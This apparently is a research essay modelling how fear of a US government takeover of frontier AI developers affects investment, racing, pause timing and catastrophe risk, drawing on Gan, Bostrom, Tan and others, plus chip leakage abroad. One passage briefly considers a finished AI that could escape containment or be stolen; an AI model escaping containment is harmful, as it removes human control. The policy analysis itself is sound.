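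But the months with the most danger need not be the months in which delay helps most. In Gan's model, knowledge from the first month protects every later model, so early delay is worth more than late delay. Gan shows this with a pause after which the developer repeats the path it would have followed. A month of pause changes cumulative hazard in two ways:

value of the month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge that a month adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use during the pause. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so the net benefit of a one-month pause is 0.117. Later, A shrinks and w grows, and from month 15.9 on, a pause does more harm than good because the model in use is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

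This ranking depends on whether lessons from weak models still hold for strong ones. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Starting at once would still cut the probability of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 47.9 points from the best start. These large gains come from pauses in which the developer moves its capability research compute into safety research and learns more than twice as fast as usual, and a drop in investment does not cause such a shift.

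How much a funding squeeze helps safety therefore depends on what researchers can learn before the strongest models exist. If methods for testing and controlling today's models also work on the strongest ones, all 18 days of delay are useful. If the important lessons come only from models in the second half of the takeoff, a 10% squeeze gives researchers less than two extra days with those models.

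Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible. Before then, researchers lack the system that matters most, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Afterwards, they can study that system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at the earlier moderate rate, and very slow progress after that. For many cases he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In several of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up development before AGI.

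Gan's model is less favorable to late pauses partly because the dangerous AI stays in use while development stops, whereas Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment. If a developer can keep a finished AI contained, the harm from exposure, w, is close to zero, and even a late month of pausing has a positive value in Gan's formula. If the AI can still escape or be stolen, some of that harm remains. So the value of a late pause depends heavily on security.

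Fear of a takeover seems to fit poorly with the timing Bostrom favors. Investors hold back years before their money would produce a finished system, so most of the delay falls in the phase he would shorten. The same fear also encourages early release, which would shorten the pause he considers most useful.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of old age or disease. If a safe launch would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, they would live longer on average with an immediate launch than with none, as long as the risk of universal death was below about 97%. This calculation does not show whether delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom says in the forum version that he had also planned to study the timing that minimizes existential risk, but set it aside. Haggstrom, in *Full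 speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". Readers can reject Bostrom's willingness to accept high risks and still agree that safety research may go fastest once the real system exists.

### How a slowdown can be undone

An early pause can delay the end of a takeoff by less than the length of the pause. If a developer pauses capability research for 12 months at the start of Gan's takeoff and then resumes at full speed, the takeoff ends only 5.2 months late. The developer's stock of chips quadruples during the pause, so it completes the remaining research faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same effect when a leading country pauses. A rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started advancing at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it started two years later.

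Unused chips or better algorithms can pile up during a slowdown and then allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a problem many people call an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can do harm, and adds that the world would have had less chance to get used to weaker AI. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. This last worry applies less to a funding squeeze, which nobody has to announce or defend.

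A squeeze also leaves fewer idle chips than a pause, because developers buy fewer in the first place. But chip designs and algorithms would continue to improve, especially if other countries and industries kept paying for them. An investor who returned after two years would get more computing per dollar than one who had invested throughout. Some of the missing investment could come back all at once, for example if Congress rejected a takeover bill for good or guaranteed full compensation.

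The takeover itself could also end the slowdown. Once the state owns a developer, private investors' fears no longer matter, and a government that took control because it considered AI vital for defense might spend heavily. Suppose fear leaves a developer with 10% less compute for the first year of the takeoff, and the state then seizes it. In Gan's equations, if the state only replaces the missing compute, the takeoff ends in month 18.3. If the state provides 13% more compute than the developer would have had without the fear, the takeoff ends in month 18.0, the same as without the fear. If it provides twice as much, the takeoff ends in month 16.7, more than a month earlier than if nobody had feared a takeover.

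Such a sprint would not necessarily be more dangerous. On Gan's assumptions, doubling the compute at that point slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe, to about 73%, because the world spends less time with dangerous models before the takeoff ends. Gan finds a similar effect for a 12-month pause if safety research achieves nothing. An early pause then lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points because the takeoff finishes faster afterwards, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

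Both results assume that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the finished AI remains dangerous, completing the takeoff with less safety knowledge is much worse. Both also assume that a step in capability is equally risky at any speed. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning that a fast catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. That seems plausible for a government in a hurry, whose staff would have less time to test each model before starting the next. The AI Futures Project thinks rapid change would make it hard to keep the risk even to 1% a month, since companies would need plans ready for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected.

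## Does a smaller expected prize make labs race less?

A cut in investment slows developers by leaving them with fewer chips. The fear of a takeover might also change how quickly they try to advance with the chips they have. Developers hurry partly because they expect the leader to earn far more than the others. If they expect the state to take those earnings, they may see less reason to hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's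 success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where μ is the highest possible skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With five teams and μ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 80% to 60%.

Suppose a team with an enmity of 0.5 values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.5, and the state takes a quarter of whatever the winner gains. The team then values its own success at only 0.75, so its enmity falls to one third and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. But a team with an enmity of 1 places no value on a rival's success, so its enmity stays at 1 unless the state takes everything. A smaller prize therefore slows the race only if it makes winning less valuable relative to a rival's success.

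### What a month of delay costs

Gan quantifies this comparison using the takeoff model in which three developers at full speed finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Every developer that survives to the end owns a business worth B. One of them also wins the racing prize, Π, the extra commercial value that goes to the leader. A catastrophe at any developer destroys both B and Π for everyone.

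Gan assumes the racing prize is three times B, so if B is $100 billion, the prize is $300 billion. With three equal developers, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, which is worth $100 billion on average. Adding B brings each developer's expected value at the end to $200 billion.

If one developer takes an extra month, it receives this value a month later, which costs it $0.5 billion at Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month. It also falls behind its rivals. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start by 2.5. Falling a month behind two equal rivals lowers the developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. The delay therefore costs $5.5 billion in total, or 2.75% of what the developer expects to have.

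In return, the developer makes a catastrophe less likely. If all three took the extra month, cumulative hazard would fall by V, the value of a month. A single developer contributes a third of the hazard, so by waiting alone it gets only a third of V. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. For any number of developers, the condition is

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

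N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves the odds, and is 0.075 a month here. π is the racing prize's share of the industry's value at the end, which in the example is 300 ÷ (300 + 3 × 100), or one half. The right-hand side is the minimum that the value of a month has to reach. For three developers it is 0.75% + 7.5%, which Gan rounds to 8.3% a month.

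If the same rule bound all three developers, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize whatever speed they all moved at. The takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value at which three racing developers put 50% of their compute into research, so the model assumes that the prize drives the race and can't be used as evidence for this. The model is still useful for comparing takeovers, because a takeover can affect r, Π and B differently.

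### Three kinds of takeover

Gan does not apply the condition to takeovers. The cases in this table extend it to them, using Gan's equations and baseline numbers:

| What developers expect the state to take | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Everything, with a 1% chance each month until the finish | 11.3 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
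| Half of every developer's final value | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Two thirds of the racing prize only | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two thirds of the prize, plus the 1% monthly chance of taking everything | 7.5 | 34% | 20.2 months | 70% |

A risk of takeover that lasts until the race ends gives developers a reason to hurry. If the chance of losing everything is 1% a month, each month of delay costs another $2 billion in the example, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The hurdle rises by three percentage points because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger. In the model, the value of a month never reaches that hurdle. It is about 9.2% even at the model's limit, where developers put 95% of their compute into research and 5% into safety. They therefore race as fast as the model allows.

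Much smaller hazards have a similar effect. A hazard of 2% a year would raise the research share to about two thirds, shorten the takeoff to 16.4 months and raise the probability of catastrophe to 78%. A hazard of about 4% a year would be enough to push developers to the ceiling.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that impatience favors racing, in a model with no finish line. Two firms earn profits throughout and choose how fast to advance, while safety improves at a fixed rate. When AI capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a danger of disaster that can grow with the gap. Firms that discount the future more heavily are harder to keep at a safe pace, because they care less about the greater danger later in the race. If the danger doesn't grow with the gap, the discount rate doesn't affect whether firms can sustain a safe pace.

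In Gan's model, an equal proportional cut to the prize has no effect on the race. If the state takes half of everything a developer will own, a month of delay costs the developer $2.75 billion instead of $5.5 billion. But surviving is also worth half as much, so the developer makes the same choice. The 50% stock tax in Senator Sanders's bill and the 5% stake that Sam Altman reportedly suggested resemble such a cut. They could discourage investors from buying new shares, but they wouldn't change how a developer divides a given number of chips between research and customers.

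The effect is very different if the state takes only the racing prize. If it takes $200 billion of the $300 billion prize and leaves each developer's $100 billion business untouched, coming first matters less. The hurdle falls to 4.5%, the takeoff takes almost a year longer and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. If the state took the whole prize, the takeoff would last 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%.

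The risk of a takeover can shrink the prize for winning without a special tax. Suppose the government has a 50% chance of seizing the winner's whole company without compensation, and leaves the losers alone. The winner would own $400 billion but expects to keep $200 billion. A loser keeps $100 billion, so winning is worth only $100 billion more than losing, the same as when the state takes two thirds of the prize. If the chance of seizure rose above 75%, the winner would expect to keep less than a loser, so developers would rather come second. Even without a takeover, firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out.

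Real threats probably combine several of these effects. If developers expect the state to take two thirds of the prize and also fear losing everything before the race ends, the safety benefit shrinks, and a takeover hazard of about 14% a year would cancel it. In Gan's 25% scenario, taking two thirds of the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe only to about 17%, and a hazard of about 2% a year would cancel that gain.

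Fear of a takeover could therefore speed up or slow the race, depending on whether finishing early protects the owners. It might, if they could sell their shares or pay themselves large dividends before politicians acted. But if Bostrom is right that enormous profits tempt politicians most, winning makes a takeover more likely, and the fear should discourage racing. However, no American proposal from 2026 singles out the winner. The Sanders bill would take half of every large AI company.

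### More at stake than the final prize

Gan's model holds the growth of compute fixed, whatever investors fear, but a smaller prize would probably also lead developers to buy fewer chips. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, competition for a few dominant positions leads AI companies to invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand responds less to price, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

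Suppose the state's claim on the winnings removed all of that excess, using the lower estimate, and developers had a third less compute throughout the takeoff. In Gan's equations, the takeoff would then last 20.4 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 70% if safety research did not slow down. An equal cut for every developer could therefore reduce danger by lowering investment, even though it would not change how they use their chips.

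The risk of a state takeover before the race ends reduces investment, but it also makes developers hurry. When that risk is 2% a year, developers in the model put a third more of their compute into research, which shortens the takeoff. They would need about 25% less compute for the takeoff to return to its original length. The earlier estimate was that a 2% risk cuts investment by about 6% to 12%, so the takeoff would still be shorter than it was without the risk.

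But Gan's model very likely exaggerates how much developers hurry. Its developers earn nothing from customers before the race ends, so they can withhold compute from customers without losing money. Real developers need revenue from customers to help pay for their next chips, and the fear of a takeover may even lead them to move chips from research to serving customers.

In Gan's model, halving the value of every developer leaves the race unchanged because a catastrophe destroys only what the developer would have owned. But a large enough catastrophe would also kill the executives who run these companies, and no tax reduces that loss. The less money they expect to keep, the more their own survival counts in the decision. An equal cut for every developer might therefore slow the race a little, if executives take the danger seriously.

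### Sharing the prize or seizing it

Developers in Gan's model count a third of the danger they add. In the model of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a catastrophe has no influence at all on who launches AGI or when. Two rivals could each launch now. Launching costs I, and with probability p the AGI is safe and worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival D, whoever launched. The follower receives a share f of the value. Each rival compares two payoffs:

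launching first: (1 − f) × pV − (1 − p) × D − I

letting the rival launch: f × pV − (1 − p) × D

If launching an AI first costs a lab $10 billion and earns it $100 billion if the AI is safe, the follower earns nothing, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each lab $200 billion, then launching has an expected loss of $60 billion. Letting the rival launch has an expected loss of $100 billion, so each lab tries to launch first. If a catastrophe costs ten times as much, the expected losses are $960 billion and $1,000 billion. Launching is still better by $40 billion, because the expected cost of catastrophe is the same whichever lab launches.

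Tan's result depends on the assumption that if the first developer waits, its rival will launch immediately and just as dangerously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and restraint can last if the shared danger is high enough. Tan's model therefore describes the last days of a race better than the years of investment before it.

Giving the follower half of the value removes the pressure to launch first, because the leader gains nothing extra by doing so and still has to pay the launch cost. A somewhat smaller share also helps. Without sharing, the rivals in the example launch as soon as AGI is worth more than $20 billion. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until it was worth $420 billion. The rivals would also wait until then if the follower were guaranteed about 48% of the value.

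Confiscation discourages racing much less than giving the same money to the follower would. If the state takes half of the leader's winnings, launching has an expected loss of $85 billion, still less than the $100 billion loss from waiting. If that half went to the follower instead, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $75 billion, and neither rival would want to go first. Each dollar moved from the leader to the follower narrows the gap between them by two dollars, twice as much as a dollar the state keeps.

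The state would have to take more than 80% of the winnings to stop the launch in this example, leaving too little to cover the $10 billion launch cost. It would have to take about 95% to make the rivals as patient as the planner. If the rivals had already paid the launch cost, even a small remaining share would make them launch.

Confiscation looks more effective in Gan's model mainly because the losing labs keep valuable businesses. Current markets are closer to Gan's assumption, since the leading models perform similarly and several companies earn money from them. If the first AGI let its owner dominate everyone, as Tan assumes, second place would be worth very little. To slow the race, a state would then have to take nearly everything from the winner or guarantee the losers a share.

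Even if the state confiscated all the winnings, a developer might still race because it believes its own AGI would be safer than a rival's. Tan calls this extra reason to launch the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. Suppose the developer in the example gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. By launching first, it expects to prevent $20 billion in losses at a cost of $10 billion, so it launches even if the state takes all the winnings. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

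### How many developers race

A takeover threat could also change the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams generally make disaster more likely, though the effect can reverse if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In Gan's model, each developer in a larger field counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize:

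| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. Gan also considers the case where each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Two developers then race almost as hard as three, but the probability of catastrophe is only about 56%, because there is one fewer developer that could cause it. With four developers, it is about 83%.

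In Gan's model, every developer keeps its own compute as the field grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. More firms again mean more danger, because a larger part of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

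The same cutoff determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When many firms are competing, they also make it more dangerous, but with only a few firms they can make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. A takeover threat that cuts funding could therefore make AI safer if the field is crowded, but more dangerous if only two or three developers remain.

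The threat of a takeover is more likely to reduce the number of frontier developers than to increase it. Training the strongest models takes billions of dollars, so newcomers need investors who will accept a long wait for profits. A large company with its own cash can carry on when such investors leave. The number of developers would rise instead if engineers left a seized developer to found new ones, or if companies split up to stay below a size limit. But the limit in the Sanders bill is too low for splitting up to help most frontier developers.

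An actual takeover could leave the number of racers unchanged. If the state seizes one of three developers and runs it at full speed, three are still racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a public developer can help if it is cautious. UChicago Harris describes such a project as one that puts safety before speed and encourages private competitors to be more careful too.

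## Would capital and development move to other countries?

The estimates so far assume a leakage rate of zero, meaning that developers in other countries replace none of the lost American development, though they may replace part of it. Suppose the fear of a takeover reduces American frontier developers' spending from $100 billion a year to $80 billion. If developers in other countries replace 40% of the lost $20 billion, world spending falls by $12 billion, or 12% of the original American total.

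World spending rises only if leakage exceeds 100%. Danger can rise sooner, if each dollar does more harm in its new home because the government there oversees developers less:

| Leakage rate | Extra spending abroad | Change in world spending | Danger of a dollar abroad, relative to one in the US, that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | −$18 billion | 10 times |
| 40% | $8 billion | −$12 billion | 2.5 times |
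| 80% | $16 billion | −$4 billion | 1.25 times |
| 100% | $20 billion | None | Equal |
| 120% | $24 billion | +$4 billion | 0.83 times |

The last column assumes that less spending lowers the danger in the first place, which it may not do if safety research shrinks too.

An American developer can build its next data center abroad. Leakage can also occur without anyone moving, when a foreign rival grows at home because American developers are competing less for chips, engineers and customers.

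### Where the chips are

The United States has by far the largest share of the world's AI compute. Since 2022, 72% of new compute has gone there, while about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, has gone to China (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese article on the same data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers operating or under construction in July 2026 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

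These figures show no shift away from the United States, but they are too early to rule one out because companies order chips long in advance.

Other countries could absorb a modest shift of AI spending from the United States. If spending is proportional to compute, and 40% of a 20% cut in American spending moved abroad, the shift would equal about 5.8% of world compute. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% between them, so their compute would have to grow by a third to absorb it all. World AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Growing at that pace, these countries would need less than three months, or less than one month if the American cut were 5%. It is less clear whether American money, companies, engineers and chips could move there.

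### Money and company headquarters

Investors' money can move within days, since a fund can sell its stake in one company and buy into another. But investors who want a frontier AI company outside the US government's reach have few to choose from. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, by Epoch AI's count. US rules have also restricted investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), large institutions worry about their exposure to China, so the fund managers who invest for them require Chinese-founded startups to restructure abroad.

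Frightened investors may also leave AI altogether, in which case their money would not go to AI developers in other countries. The closest large-scale example is China's crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and barred companies that tutor schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit. A state-backed investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Yet total venture investment in China rose in 2021, as investors turned to chips, robotics and biotechnology, which the government favored. It fell in 2022, but Covid lockdowns, higher American interest rates and new export controls also deterred investors that year. At first, investors mostly moved their money between Chinese industries. American investors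 who gave up on frontier developers might similarly buy shares in power companies or drug makers.

A company can reincorporate abroad within months, but the US government may still have power over it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block them. The United States also generally still taxes a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its previous shareholders keep at least 80% of it.

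The developer would also have to move its models abroad, and the US government has shown that it can block their export. Its June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 was an export control. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, access to Fable or to Mythos, a more specialized model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The public did not regain access to Fable until July 1.

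In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but the laws that authorized it remain in force, so a government that expected a developer to move abroad could reinstate it.

Export controls on software can fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because researchers and programmers had published the methods. Someone could copy a frontier model just as easily, but they would still need many chips to serve it to customers, and more to train its successor.

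### Manus moves to Singapore

The startup Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out multistep tasks, tried to leave China's jurisdiction. Its founders had started it in Beijing but wanted Western capital, and its investors worried about American scrutiny of Chinese companies. By mid-2025, Manus had replaced its Beijing-centered structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company. It moved 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the rest of its 120 employees, according to UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney.

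In December 2025 Meta bought the AI startup Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would keep no Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. On January 8 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). On April 27, after Meta had completed the purchase, China's planning agency prohibited it and told everyone involved to withdraw (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

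China could enforce the order because it could still keep Manus's two cofounders in the country. It barred them from leaving, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. In June, early investors including Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By August, Manus was separating from Meta and preparing to delete some user data going back to December, according to eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

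So a small company moved its headquarters and key engineers within months, and its home government undid the sale within a year of the move. The founders were not fleeing a Chinese takeover, so the case is weak evidence of how many companies would leave out of fear of one. It does show that a company that moves abroad is still exposed to its home government while that government can stop its founders at an airport. Fortune also points out that moving to Singapore did not save TikTok from a ban in the United States or enable the fashion retailer Shein to list its shares in New York.

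China has since made leaving harder. In May, Bloomberg reported travel restrictions on AI founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) explains that outbound investment rules in force since July 1 also address "offshore washing". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rules expressly prohibit companies from getting around the limits by relocating technical staff, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training abroad.

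The United States has no comparable ban on engineers leaving. But a government willing to seize a developer might also be willing to restrict exits, so a company that wanted to leave would have to do so before that happened.

### Researchers

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier lab engineer writing as jhallard argues that the main weakness of any takeover is that staff would leave. Many core researchers are already rich, so higher pay does little to keep them, and some chose their employer for its mission. The government can replace a chief executive but can't make researchers work 80 hours a week. In one of the essay's four possible outcomes, talent and capital move to foreign labs and open-source projects, and the United States loses its lead.

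The essay presents this as a thought experiment, and its evidence of mobility comes from people changing jobs within the United States. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can join a rival without moving house, which is a much smaller step than moving a family to Abu Dhabi. Hiring the right people may also not be enough to catch up. jhallard notes that Meta offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still trailed the leading American labs in early 2026.

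Fear of a takeover could also discourage researchers from moving to the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has dropped 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in 2025 alone. Fear of a takeover cannot explain a decline that began so early. But people who have not yet settled in the United States can choose another country more easily than those who have, so the threat of a takeover would probably affect them first.

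### Chips and electricity

Data centers are the slowest to move. Owners rarely relocate a working one, so the main question is where they build the next. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and that a one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 study that models returns on data centers, concludes that how soon a site gets power matters most, and that energy prices and tax incentives are secondary. If the owner of the earlier $10 billion data center has already paid for the chips, a seven-month wait for power costs as much as a 2% yearly chance of a takeover without compensation, even without counting the value the chips lose as they age. A developer would therefore have to fear a takeover fairly strongly to choose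 a slower site abroad.

American projects currently move faster than those in most other countries, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this lead fragile because grid capacity is tightening, permitting rules are getting stricter and local opposition is growing. If these pressures make building in the United States slow, even a slight fear of a takeover could be enough to make companies build abroad.

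Export controls keep most of the investment lost to fear of a takeover from becoming AI chips in China. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. More money would not quickly solve Huawei's production problems.

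Smugglers get around export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China, about a third of all the compute in the country. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, and says they would fill one or two leading AI supercomputers.

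Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. This may be the easiest route for leakage to China. If American developers rented less capacity in Malaysia or the Gulf, Chinese customers could rent some of it instead, without bringing any chips into China.

### Data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states have the energy and money that a departing developer would need most. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that campus would cost about $200 billion. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion as it builds toward 2.2 gigawatts of data centers. By comparison, the largest American technology companies are spending about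 $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

These data centers would offer little protection from Washington, because they run on American chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get those chips. If a developer moved to Abu Dhabi after a dispute with the White House, Washington could block its next shipment.

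Investors who compare countries also have to weigh the risk of war against the chance that Congress passes a takeover bill. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the American and Israeli attack on Iran, could slow the expansion of data centers and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Building abroad to prevent a seizure

To protect an AI developer, Bostrom proposes keeping the company in the United States and spreading a significant part of its computing power across overseas data centers in several countries, as far as security allows. If the United States broke its promises to foreign shareholders, the host countries could seize the data centers on their soil as a last resort. He also imagines a technical lock that would let a certain number of parties, acting together, disable critical hardware remotely.

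If the US government owned the parent company, it would also own the foreign subsidiaries and could order their managers to hand over control. Only a host government willing to defy the United States could prevent that, and few would want to risk their supply of chips.

Host governments may also be tempted to seize data centers. Suppose the yearly chance of an uncompensated seizure in the United States is 2%. If a developer keeps half its data centers in a country with no such risk, its expected loss falls from 2% of their total value a year to 1%. If the host government is just as likely to seize its half, the expected loss is still 2%, and the split only makes it less likely that the developer loses everything at once. Many countries protect owners less well than the United States does, as Bohn and Deacon's research on oil and forests illustrates.

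If the plan did work, it would reduce the fear of a takeover and restore some of the investment that the fear had deterred, both in the United States and abroad. It would also give thieves more places to steal a model from. But the same company, with the same safety staff, would still be in charge, so investment that moved abroad this way might be less dangerous than investment that went to a foreign rival.

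### Would the Sanders bill drive developers away?

The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the technology industry is highly mobile and that the 50% stock tax "could trigger offshoring to reduce the tax burden". For a company worth $1 trillion, avoiding the tax would save shareholders $500 billion, enough to build more than twelve gigawatts of data centers elsewhere.

A developer that wanted to leave the United States would have trouble finding somewhere else to go. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that only a handful of countries have the compute, talent, data and capital to build competitive frontier models, and that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to doing so independently. About 70% of the national AI projects it discusses have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A developer that moved to a country with one of these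 projects might well end up in a data center run by Amazon or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, own 71% of the world's AI compute.

Magness's second point, that companies which stayed could be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, is more plausible. They would find it harder to sell new shares, and rivals could win their customers even if no one emigrated. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise argues that government ownership would weaken America's position by undermining private investment and competition. It bases this on the general history of state control over technology and gives no example of a developer that left.

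### How much might leak?

Nobody has measured how much AI activity moves abroad in this way, known as leakage, but economists have studied it for carbon emissions. When one country makes its factories pay for emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) compared 25 modeling studies and found typical leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. Observed leakage has often been smaller. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had pushed production abroad, though permits were cheap in those years and many factories received them free.

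Like a steel mill, a data center costs billions, needs a great deal of power, and stays where it was built. But steel is expensive to ship, while a customer in Ohio can use a model running in Norway almost as easily as one in Virginia. Leakage should therefore be higher in AI than in steel, at least where the customers' own government lets them use models running abroad.

Prices can cause leakage too. If some countries burn less oil, oil gets cheaper and others burn more. The same could happen with chips, and the effect could be stronger because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip and cannot quickly make more. While chips are scarce, other buyers will take any that a developer doesn't buy because it fears a takeover. If only Anthropic fears one, the buyer is probably another American company, and the chips stay in American hands. If a threat covers the whole American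 industry, as the Sanders bill does, more of the chips would go to Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

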